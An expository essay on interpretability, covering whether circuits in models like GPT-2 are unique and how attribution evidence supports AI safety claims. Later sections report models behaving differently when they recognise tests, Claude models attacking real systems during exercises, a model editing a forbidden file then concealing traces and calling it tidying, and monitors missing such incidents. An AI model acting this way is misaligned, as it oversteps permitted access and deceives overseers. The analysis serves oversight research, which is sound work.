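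They also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It was too large for them to count all its valid circuits, but the last few layers alone contained 3,209. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, looked for conditions that make circuits unique in similar networks. Wider hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on large weights, were only weakly correlated with uniqueness. Task complexity was a strong predictor, with simpler tasks producing more redundant circuits. These results suggest being especially doubtful that a circuit is unique when a large model performs a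 simple task.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Nobody can list all the circuits of a language model. Instead, Chen and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for counterexamples to uniqueness. They began with DiscoGP, a search method that learns for each edge a probability of keeping it, and repeated the search with an extra penalty for reusing edges from circuits already found. The method minimises

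loss = task error + λ₁·size + λ₂·incompleteness + λ₃·overlap,

where the weights λ set the importance of each term. Incompleteness is high if the rest of the model can still do the task, and overlap is the sum of the keeping probabilities of previously used edges, divided by the total number of edges.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting subgraphs "sheaves" because they must perform the task when all other edges are set to zero. Ordinary circuit tests often fill in the missing edges with activations from other prompts, which can carry useful information. The search found two such subgraphs for IOI in GPT-2 small.

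| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. The overlap is small, but roughly twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. Without the penalty, two searches with different random seeds found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%.

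The two circuits differ mostly in their edges. They share 64.2% of the nodes used by either one, so a list of important nodes would distinguish them much less clearly than a list of edges.

The search also found pairs of accurate circuits for eight other tasks, including grammatical agreement and completing Python documentation, with overlaps of only 5.1% to 11.0%. Chen and colleagues then collected 20 circuits for IOI, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. These circuits together used 7,382 edges, but only 11 edges were in all 20. In a second model, Pythia-160M, 20 IOI circuits had 39 edges in common out of 11,470, although their average accuracy was only about 80%.

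Other search methods gave unstable results even without a penalty. ACDC visits the attention heads of a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues varied this order, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every circuit. Edge attribution patching chose different edges when only the names in the prompts changed.

These experiments show that a circuit search can find many accurate circuits for the same task. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that these circuits are competing mechanisms already active in the normal model.

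### Working alone and being used

The model's accuracy without circuit A is evidence against treating B as a working backup. Deleting A removes only 96 of B's edges and leaves the other 1,193 (93%) in place, but accuracy falls to 46.2%. If B could take over from A in the otherwise intact model, the model should still do the task.

The shared edges may matter much more than expected from their number. Alternatively, B may work only when every edge outside it is set to zero. Doing so also removes components that work against the right answer, and these remain when only A is deleted. A more informative test would delete the 1,062 edges that are in A but not in B. If the model then failed, B would be sufficient on its own but not with the other remaining edges active.

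Chen and colleagues' own results suggest that the shared edges are important. The 11 edges common to the 20 IOI circuits reached over 90% accuracy by themselves, whereas 20 random sets of about 900 edges, out of about 32,500, would almost certainly have no edge in common. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is also a strict test, because an edge that each search finds with a probability of 90% would appear in all 20 circuits only about 12% of the time. So the shrinking intersection does not show that the circuits lack a common core.

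Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 edges further, to a circuit of three that scores 86.7% alone. These edges run from the input to the MLP in the first layer, from that MLP to attention head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. When they banned these three edges, DiscoGP found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full IOI task. Circuits A and B both score 100%, so each probably contains at least one of the three edges.

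To find out whether the three edges were necessary, Chen and colleagues deleted them from the full model.

| Edges deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that none of the edges is indispensable, which is true of each edge by itself. But deleting any two makes the model rank the wrong name above the right one, so the result also fits the earlier finding that single ablations can hide a large joint effect. The extra damage from deleting a second edge is odd, because the three edges form a chain and deleting any one should already break it. That damage must come from other routes through which these edges affect the output.

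Chen and colleagues also found accurate circuits without the three edges after splitting the IOI prompts by the order of the names. The right answer is the first name in one half of the prompts, as in "Mary and John ... John gave a drink to", and the second name in the other half. These circuits may perform an easier task, because a circuit for only one half could succeed by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name occurs twice.

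In the intact model, head 10.7 lowers the right name's logit. The three-edge circuit keeps the edge that supplies the content the head reads, but not the edges that determine where it attends. The head therefore probably attends equally to all positions and lowers the logit of every word it reads. Since the wrong name occurs twice, its logit would fall more, leaving the right name with the higher logit. If this explanation is correct, the circuit is sufficient to produce the right answer, but it does so by a method the intact model does not use.

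Running the search on untrained networks would also help as a control. Chen and colleagues do not appear to have done this, since "Random Init" in their tables refers to random starting values for the search, not random network weights. The search resembles training because it adjusts about 32,500 switches until the task succeeds. If it found equally accurate circuits in an untrained network, finding two in GPT-2 would reveal little about what GPT-2 had learned.

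*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a control for a different concern, comparing each of its circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges from the same trained model. Every circuit outperformed the random sets. This shows that an arbitrary set of edges isn't enough to match a circuit's performance, but it doesn't show that the search would fail on an untrained network.

### The argument from counting

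Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose a model has 20 edges, each of which changes the difference between two logits by between −1 and 1, and these changes add up. There are 184,756 ways to choose a set of ten edges, and each set's total effect lies between −10 and 10. If we divide this range into 2,000 intervals of width 0.01, at least one interval must contain the totals of 93 or more sets, which therefore have almost the same effect on the output.

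In general, let E be the number of edges, s the size of a circuit, B the largest effect of an edge on any output value, and δ the permitted difference. Let D be the number of output values to match, which is the number of prompts times the number of values recorded for each. Two circuits must have nearly the same effect if

C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D,

where C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose s edges from E, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A stricter version of the condition ensures that the two circuits also have little overlap.

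The guarantee weakens quickly as prompts are added, because the number of prompts is in the exponent. With two prompts, the 20-edge example has 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million combinations of intervals, far more than the 184,756 sets. In the proof, each head and MLP contributes one removable term, so E = 156 for GPT-2 small. There are fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size, while the right-hand side is at least 2^D, so the condition cannot hold for a test with 156 or more prompts, even if the analyst records only one number per prompt.

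Even when the condition holds, it shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and two useless circuits might also resemble each other. The conclusion that both perform the task depends on a separate assumption that a circuit's logits stay close to the full model's. The proof also assumes that edge effects add up approximately linearly around the full model, which is doubtful for circuits that leave out about 96% of the edges. The argument makes it plausible that many similar circuits exist, but the circuits that Chen and colleagues found are stronger evidence.

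### Different edges, one mechanism

Circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task in which a model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. It used five sets of words for this task. Four sets each came from a different frequency band in the training data, and the fifth mixed the bands. Running three ACDC searches for each set in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

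Searches found circuits with different edges, both when repeated on the same band and when run on different bands. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%. The differences between bands therefore may not mean that models handle rare and common words differently.

The next test measured whether edges found in only one band were especially useful there. The experimenters took the edges common to all five sets, added those specific to one band, and recorded the gain in accuracy on every band. The average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band where the edges were found. The edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all models except the smallest. The low overlap therefore came mostly from edges that were interchangeable or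 helped everywhere.

To check that the tests could detect separate mechanisms, the experimenters trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. In these models, the tests correctly found differences in both the circuits' edges and their behaviour.

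The result explains why low overlap alone is weak evidence for several mechanisms. It does not establish what Chen and colleagues' circuits do, because their search avoids edges it has already used, while the copying study varied only the words. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analytic choices and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. An analyst therefore has to test each new pair of circuits, for example by checking whether they succeed and fail on the same unfamiliar prompts.

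Sometimes different circuits reflect real differences between prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that averaging over varied examples can combine several mechanisms into one circuit. It proposes grouping the examples and finding a circuit for each group. In one arithmetic case with Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit from a group of mostly three-number problems also worked on two-number problems, but the circuit for two-number problems did not work on three-number ones.

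### Ruling out circuits

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that does the task, but several circuits may tie for smallest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, an OR network in which components A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1. A alone, B alone and the two together all reproduce the output. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair, which is the only option that describes the redundancy, and still leaves no way to choose between A and B.

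A better criterion is that the circuit should respond to damage as the full network does. In the next table, the analyst sets one component to 0, which has no effect on a circuit that already leaves it out.

| Circuit | Output if intact | Output if A is set to 0 | Output if B is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | X | 0 | X |
| B alone | X | X | 0 |
| A and B | X | X | X |
| Full network | X | X | X |

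Only the circuit with both components matches the full network in every column. Single ablations are enough to rule out the incomplete circuits here, because they affect those circuits but not the full network. With more components, the analyst may have to compare the effects of many joint ablations, and the circuit that passes will usually be larger.

We can also require a circuit to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just its preference between two names. Chen and colleagues compared these requirements using Edge Pruning. The table gives the lowest overlap between any two circuits found with different seeds.

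| Task and requirement | Lowest overlap | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, right answer only | 6.4% | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI, all probabilities | 34.0% | 499 | 97.0% |
| Python documentation, right answer only | 10.9% | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Python documentation, all probabilities | 34.4% | 3,428 | 88.3% |

The stricter requirement made the circuits more alike, but also larger and somewhat less accurate. Some of the added edges may support predictions unrelated to the task. The circuits were still far from identical, so the requirement narrowed the set of possible circuits but left more than one.

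The choice of units involves a similar tradeoff. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across inputs, but circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied across inputs. An analyst who uses whole components can therefore find a stable circuit that reveals little about the task.

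An analyst can also limit the claim to particular prompts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Restricting a claim to confident answers might therefore make uniqueness more plausible, but it excludes the uncertain cases. Grouping prompts by mechanism also narrows each claim, and the IOI example shows that it can make the task easier.

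Repeating the search is a simpler precaution. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* raised accuracy by about five percentage points by keeping the edges chosen in most of the repeated searches. This reduces variation caused by the search, but an edge that a method chooses reliably may still reflect the method's bias. Repetition also takes considerable computing time, as the 75 circuits and their preparation took about 736 GPU-hours.

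### Faithfulness at every step

A circuit can match a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model produced them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement on outputs "behavioural faithfulness". They propose a stronger standard, "explanatory faithfulness", which measures how closely an explanation's intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer.

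The comparison is with what they call the model's ur-explanation, an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They think a trained network already contains this account and that researchers try to recover it, so they have a reason to reject some circuits that perform perfectly. For example, if the three-edge IOI circuit works by spreading head 10.7's attention evenly, the circuit does not match what that head does in the intact model.

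In an appendix to the paper's preprint, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known argument for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are approximately true. The argument is that if our theories were badly wrong, their accurate predictions would be a miracle. They first apply it to neural networks, whose success on new data suggests that their internal representations correspond to real features of the world. They then apply it to explanations of those networks. If an explanation accurately predicts a model's activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the activations play the roles it assigns them, then it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong. They conclude that a model's ur-explanation exists and is unique.

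The argument gives good reason to trust detailed predictions more than matching outputs, but it does not show that an explanation is the only one. If a test is easy to pass, many explanations can pass it without a miracle, as Méloux and colleagues found. Layer-by-layer matching would probably eliminate some of their circuits, because deleting the rest of a network can change the activations that remain. It would not necessarily distinguish between two readings of the same neurons, such as OR first and AND second or the reverse, because both fit exactly the same activations.

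Defining faithfulness also does not show that only one explanation is faithful, since even a precise measure can give several explanations the same score. If the standard is an exact match with every activation, the full network passes, but it is hardly an explanation. Once the analyst permits simplification, several explanations may be close enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts, purposes and need for precision.

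*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that analysts must fix the level of abstraction, meaning the set of variables an explanation may use, before they compare explanations. If they can choose any level, having the same interpretation means only having the same outputs. Fixing the level makes the comparison meaningful, but the same circuit can have different interpretations at different levels. The paper regards this non-uniqueness as an unavoidable drawback.

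### When uniqueness is unnecessary

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

The disagreement has already arisen over a method that searches for an algorithm's variables in a model's activations. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions on the directions it finds can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the model normally works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations found this way still allow people to predict and manipulate the model. Both sides can be right because they have different goals. Describing the normal mechanism requires assuming that the intervention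 activated no dormant pathways. Lin and Liu list this among the common but unstated assumptions of activation patching.

The pragmatic view is convincing when every acceptable explanation gives the same answer to the question being asked. In Koopmans's income example, economists could know the ratio of two coefficients without knowing either one. Similarly, an analyst may be able to answer a question about a model without knowing which of several circuits is right.

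Circuits A and B both show that about 4% of GPT-2 small's edges are enough to choose the right name on the tested prompts. An engineer who wants a small network for that task can use either, but would draw different conclusions from each about which edges are safe to delete from the full model. Someone who believed that A was the whole mechanism might consider most of B expendable, yet the model fails without B. The engineer therefore has to test the deletion in the full model, however well A performs alone.

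## Judging a safety claim that rests on an attribution

An engineer who deletes part of a model can immediately check whether the rest still does its job. People who use attributions for oversight (checking and controlling what a model does) often can't check their conclusions so quickly, because the behaviour that worries them may be rare or may never have appeared in a test. AI companies nevertheless publish findings about their models' internals, many of them in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Redundancy matters more for some conclusions people draw from these findings than for others.

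### Four kinds of claim

Let C be a component, or a feature inside the model, that seems to be involved in an unwanted behaviour such as deceiving users.

| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| C influences the behaviour | Some change to C changes the behaviour in some case | One valid intervention |
| Suppressing C removes the behaviour | Without C, the behaviour never occurs on a stated range of inputs | Suppression with the rest of the model free to respond, and a search for backups |
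| Watching C is enough to notice the behaviour | Whenever the behaviour occurs, C's activity reveals it | Coverage of every route to the behaviour |
| Nothing in the model does this | No set of components produces the behaviour on any input | A search of all sets and all inputs |

One good example is enough to prove the first claim, while any of the others can be refuted by one exception. To count as a good example, an intervention should keep activations within the model's normal range and change the behaviour more than an arbitrary change of the same size does. If such an intervention on C has an effect, the existence of a backup doesn't undermine that result. But a backup can hide C's influence when an intervention shows no effect, so redundancy is mostly a threat to negative results.

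A component can be useful for monitoring a behaviour but not for suppressing it. In the toy network where A and B are both active and each sufficient, suppressing A leaves the output at 10, but A's activity reveals the behaviour every time. Conversely, if every answer passes through one component, removing it stops the deceptive answers along with all the others, but monitoring it doesn't show which answers are deceptive. A monitor can also read a by-product instead of a cause, if the by-product always accompanies the behaviour.

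Nobody can carry out the search that the last claim requires. Testing joint ablations takes so much longer as the sets get larger that analysts can test only small ones, and a perfectly dormant backup looks like an irrelevant component while the rest of the model is intact. At best, an analyst can report that ablating any set of up to, say, two attention heads changed the behaviour by no more than a stated amount on a stated kind of input.

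The limit on inputs can be put in numbers. Suppose the behaviour occurs on a fraction p of inputs, and a test detects a fraction s of the cases that occur. The chance of finding nothing in n randomly drawn inputs is (1 − sp)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3/(s·n).

If a perfect test finds nothing in 3,000 inputs, the analyst can be 95% confident that the behaviour's true rate is below 0.1%. If the test catches only half of the cases, the limit rises to 0.2%. If the fraction it catches is unknown, the analyst can't report a limit. A test that inspects only one of several routes to a behaviour misses some cases, and the fraction it misses is usually unknown.

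### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better for that reason. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the AI company Anthropic studied this problem by examining the model's internals. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. They were also active when the model read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail.

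The researchers then suppressed these representations by steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations or subtracts one from them. According to Hua, who works on similar experiments, they used sparse autoencoder features and directions found by contrasting prompts that presented a scenario as fiction with prompts that presented it as real. The model then mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

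Changing the representations changed the behaviour, which is enough to show influence as long as arbitrary steering of the same strength doesn't have the same effect. This conclusion requires no assumption about redundancy. It is also useful in practice, because it means that some of the model's good results depended on its recognising the tests.

The claim that the steered model behaves as it would in real use needs more evidence, because it assumes that steering removed all of the model's awareness of being tested. A model can stop mentioning the test while other parts of it still represent it. The rate of misbehaviour under steering is therefore not an estimate of the rate after release.

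Anthropic repeated the experiment on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, reports that steering against test awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. To conclude from this that the model's honesty doesn't depend on whether it thinks it is being tested, we have to assume that no other representation of being tested kept the model honest while the researchers suppressed the ones they had found. The effect on misuse supports that conclusion a little, because it shows that the steering was strong enough to change some of the model's behavior.

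The same summary reports that test awareness was detected in the model's internals in about 29% of scenarios, and suggests that behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable signal. This is a monitoring claim, so it depends on how many cases the detector misses. The table shows how many of the apparently unaware scenarios would actually involve awareness, assuming the detector raises no false alarms.

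| Share of aware cases the detector catches | True rate of awareness | Aware cases among the other 71% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | None |
| 80% | 36% | 10% |
| 50% | 58% | 41% |

The claim "more reliable" holds in every row, because the remaining scenarios always contain a smaller share of aware cases than the whole set. The claim "reliable" would require evidence that the detector covers every form in which the model represents being tested. Some evaluators have decided they can't draw any conclusion in this situation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

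### Causing misalignment and curing it

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identifies features that produce this effect when boosted, then tests whether suppressing the same features corrects models that are already misaligned.

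Suppressing one feature of Gemma 2, labelled "Megalomaniacal Declarations", cut the share of misaligned answers to about 1% in models made misaligned by medical, legal or security data. But suppressing the features that induced misalignment most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not cure it across the three domains.

In an OR network, likewise, switching on one component produces the whole output, but switching it off removes nothing if another is still on. Boosting a feature can therefore cause strong misalignment even if suppressing it would not help a misaligned model that relies on a different route. The paper gives a similar explanation, that suppression seems to work best when the feature acts through the mechanism that drives that model's misalignment. Someone who had seen only the boosting experiments might have recommended suppressing the wrong feature.

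The opposite approach is to boost features that the harmful fine-tuning had weakened. The next table gives the share of misaligned answers for models that became misaligned through fine-tuning on medical data.

| Model and feature boosted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, "Assistant role-claims" | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen, "Safety consent warning" | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2, "Polite uncertainty markers" | 27.50% | 1.25% |

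These are reductions of 88% to 95%, and the benefit usually extended to the other domains, although models misaligned with security data remained difficult to correct. The results support the claim that boosting these features controls the behaviour on the tested questions. They don't show that the source of the misalignment is gone, because strong steering towards good behaviour can outweigh a cause that is still present. To claim removal, the researchers would also have to look for components whose influence grows under the steering, and test the steered models on questions unlike those used to choose the features.

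### What a model believed

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In July, based on what the models wrote in their reasoning, the company said they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September.

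The September assessment relied partly on resampling, in which researchers restart a model from some point in the record with altered evidence. This changes only the input, and the altered evidence has the advantage that it can be ordinary text. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 clues that its attack was unauthorised, it went ahead significantly less often. This is sufficient evidence that information about authorisation influences this model's decision in this situation.

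Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, hardly changed its actions when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the researchers had tried only the weaker clues, they would have had a null result. They couldn't have told whether the supposed belief in a simulation played no part or was one of several sufficient reasons to continue, with the others remaining after it was removed. The model's response to the unambiguous evidence shows that information about the environment could affect it, much as a full ablation can reveal an effect that a partial one doesn't.

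Anthropic concluded that the model reasoned in a biased way and was reckless, meaning that it kept pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Recklessness in this sense describes what the model did in the resampled runs, so the conclusion doesn't depend on finding a single internal cause. Anthropic was more cautious about internal states, writing that interpretability analyses "weakly suggested" a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state in some cases. It had used stronger wording in the model's June system card, writing that such analyses "indicate" awareness that some reckless actions were transgressive.

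Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file it shouldn't have had access to, then removed the traces and called this innocent tidying. Researchers found that representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active. If the labels are accurate, a monitor that read these representations would have flagged the episode. One episode doesn't establish that the representations caused the behaviour, or that they would be active in the next case. It would also help to know how often they are active when a model really is just tidying up.

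### Monitoring and absence

The usual argument for monitoring activations is that a deceptive model can hardly avoid representing deception. Anthropic raised this possibility in a post on detecting sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until a trigger appears. The argument requires that every deceptive episode involve such a representation and that the monitor detect it in whatever form it takes. A model with several representations of the same concept could meet the first requirement but not the second.

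Monitors that read text have a similar coverage problem. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the cybersecurity incidents, one set of classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic had studied in depth, another would have blocked two, and a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The test was useful mainly because it used known cases, so it measured what each monitor missed.

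Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that monitoring of the model's use inside the company "did not find any instances" of overtly malicious actions, long-term strategic deception or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). This wording is appropriate because it reports the result of a search. To support the much stronger claim that the model never does these things, the monitors would have to recognise every form of the behaviour, and the monitored work would have to resemble all other use.

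According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, s is lower for this model than for earlier ones, and an equally clean record is weaker evidence. Despite the clean record, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents.

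The search for those incidents shows how an analyst can estimate s. The first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The second scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging but limited evidence, because a scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still do so about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The scan's designers also already knew about these four, so unknown incidents may be harder to find.

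If an analyst ablates candidate components and sees no effect, the model may lack the mechanism, or the mechanism may have a backup. Researchers can measure how often a method misses mechanisms that exist by testing it on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. Hua and colleagues, for example, trained models that act differently in evaluations. If the claim is that a mechanism is absent, some of the test models should contain two routes to the behaviour, because a method that finds single mechanisms may still miss redundant ones.

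### A protected attribute

Similar problems arise with input features. Suppose an auditor reports that a lender's model does not use gender. The application form has fields for gender and occupation. The model never reads the gender field, but it rejects everyone in certain occupations. Half of the applicants are women, and 90% of the women work in those occupations, compared with 10% of the men.

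In this example, the model refuses a woman, and a refusal counts as an output of 1. The table shows the model's average output when only some of her fields are present.

| Fields present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gender | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Occupation | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Her refusal is 0.5 above the average, and the two-player Shapley formula divides this amount as follows:

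interventional: gender receives ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, and occupation receives 0.5

conditional: gender receives ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2, and occupation receives 0.3.

The interventional Shapley value of zero is consistent with the claim that the model does not use the gender field, but it doesn't prove it, because a Shapley value is an average in which positive and negative contributions can cancel. A more direct test is to switch the gender field on many applications, keep everything else the same, and check whether any decision changes. Neither the zero nor this test supports the claim that gender makes no difference to who gets a loan, since the model in this example refuses 90% of women and 10% of men.

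The conditional value of 0.2 shows that gender helps predict the decision, but not why. The lender might have chosen the occupations because people in them default more often, or the training process might have favoured them as a substitute for gender. Both histories can lead to the same function, so no attribution computed from the function can tell them apart. An auditor would need the training data, records of how the lender built the model, or evidence on whether occupation predicts default among women and among men separately.

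For a larger model, the auditor might ask whether some internal component computes the applicant's gender from other fields and passes it on. The weights determine the answer once the auditor has defined what counts as representing gender. If ablating such a component changes decisions, the component influences them. If ablating it changes nothing, the model may still use gender, because several fields can reveal gender and several components may encode it. A zero attribution for the gender field is therefore very weak evidence that nothing in the model uses gender.

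The auditor's report should therefore avoid the phrase "does not use gender", which could mean any of these things. It could instead state that switching the gender field changed no decisions on the tested applications, and that refusal rates differ by 80 percentage points. The difference in refusal rates is also easier to compute than a conditional Shapley value and probably more useful to the people affected.

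### How often papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu examined how interpretability papers move from measurements to causal claims. They object to what they call "validation metric substitution", in which a paper supports a causal claim with a good score without stating the assumptions that connect them. For example, a paper might cite a large patching effect without stating the assumption that the patch activated no dormant pathways.

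They first coded ten papers, chosen to cover four branches of the field.

| Question | Result for ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the paper have a section on identification assumptions? | None does; six discuss them partly and four not at all |
| Does it include a test that could prove the assumptions wrong? | None does; three include a partial sensitivity analysis |
| Does it substitute a validation metric for the assumptions? | Five do and three do partly |

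The two papers that clearly distinguished validation from identification were both about the failures of existing methods. A single coder made all these judgements, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, so the counts aren't estimates for the whole field.

In a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither recorded a dedicated section on identification assumptions in any paper, but an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has one. The result is therefore good evidence only that abstracts don't mention identification assumptions. The ten-paper audit remains the better source on papers' main text.

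The coders also disagreed a great deal. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer for 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

κ is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and here it was 0.26. On substitution, κ was 0.43, and the number of offending papers was 19 or 26 depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. They argue that low agreement supports their case, because it shows that papers don't state assumptions in a recognisable way. That may partly explain the low agreement, but coders who see only abstracts or have an unclear rule would also disagree.

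The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts. Lin and Liu ask authors who make causal claims to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the causal quantity.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it.
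5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

They apply this to the IOI circuit, where the list would include the assumption that the circuit contains every pathway for the task. Gong and colleagues' results show why testing an assumption is more useful than only listing it. About half of the model's preference for the right name remained after all the name movers and documented backups were removed, so the assumption would have failed the test.

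Critics might object that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, that formal disclosure is premature, or that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate. Lin and Liu answer that descriptive papers can avoid causal language, and that the norm doesn't impose a particular causal framework. The worry about boilerplate seems the most serious. Authors could respond to the third requirement with stock assumptions and stock reasons for believing them, and readers would learn little from them. Much of the norm's value therefore lies in the fourth requirement.

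### Testing against a network that knows nothing

A carefully stated claim may still rest on a method that would have produced a finding anywhere. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in them. They had run so many statistical tests that some came out positive by chance, and they had not corrected for the number of tests.

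*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends an equivalent check for neural networks. The analyst gives the same architecture random weights, runs the same analysis, and compares the results. With B randomised networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high)/(B + 1).

If the trained network beats all 20 randomised ones, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, but if one of them matches it, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

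The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment, classifiers used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. They did much better than guessing at every layer. But they did about as well on randomly initialised copies of BERT, and the difference wasn't statistically significant at any layer. Random networks still pass on information about which words a review contains, and a classifier can use it. For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, the middle layers of the trained model beat the random copies, so comparing against random copies doesn't reject every result.

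Other comparisons can be more informative than a fully random network. The paper also suggests randomising a single block, shuffling the labels, rotating the activations, or using a partly trained version of the model. If the claim is that safety training created a "concealment" feature, a version of the model from before that training would be a more relevant comparison than random weights. Several of these alternatives need no more than one run of the model, so limited compute is rarely a good reason to omit them.

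Null models protect against false discoveries but don't rule out redundant mechanisms. If a circuit does far better than anything found in random networks, training probably produced it, but a second circuit might pass the same test. *Dead Salmons* therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence, for example "either pathway suffices", instead of choosing one. Further experiments can then shorten the list. A null model doesn't help with a negative finding either, because the analyst needs a network that is known to contain the mechanism.

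### Is prediction and control enough?

On the pragmatic view, much of this is unnecessary if an explanation allows prediction and control in new cases. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 version of this view by Neel Nanda and others, who recommend judging interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. For example, concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve, and steering can reliably make a model refuse requests.

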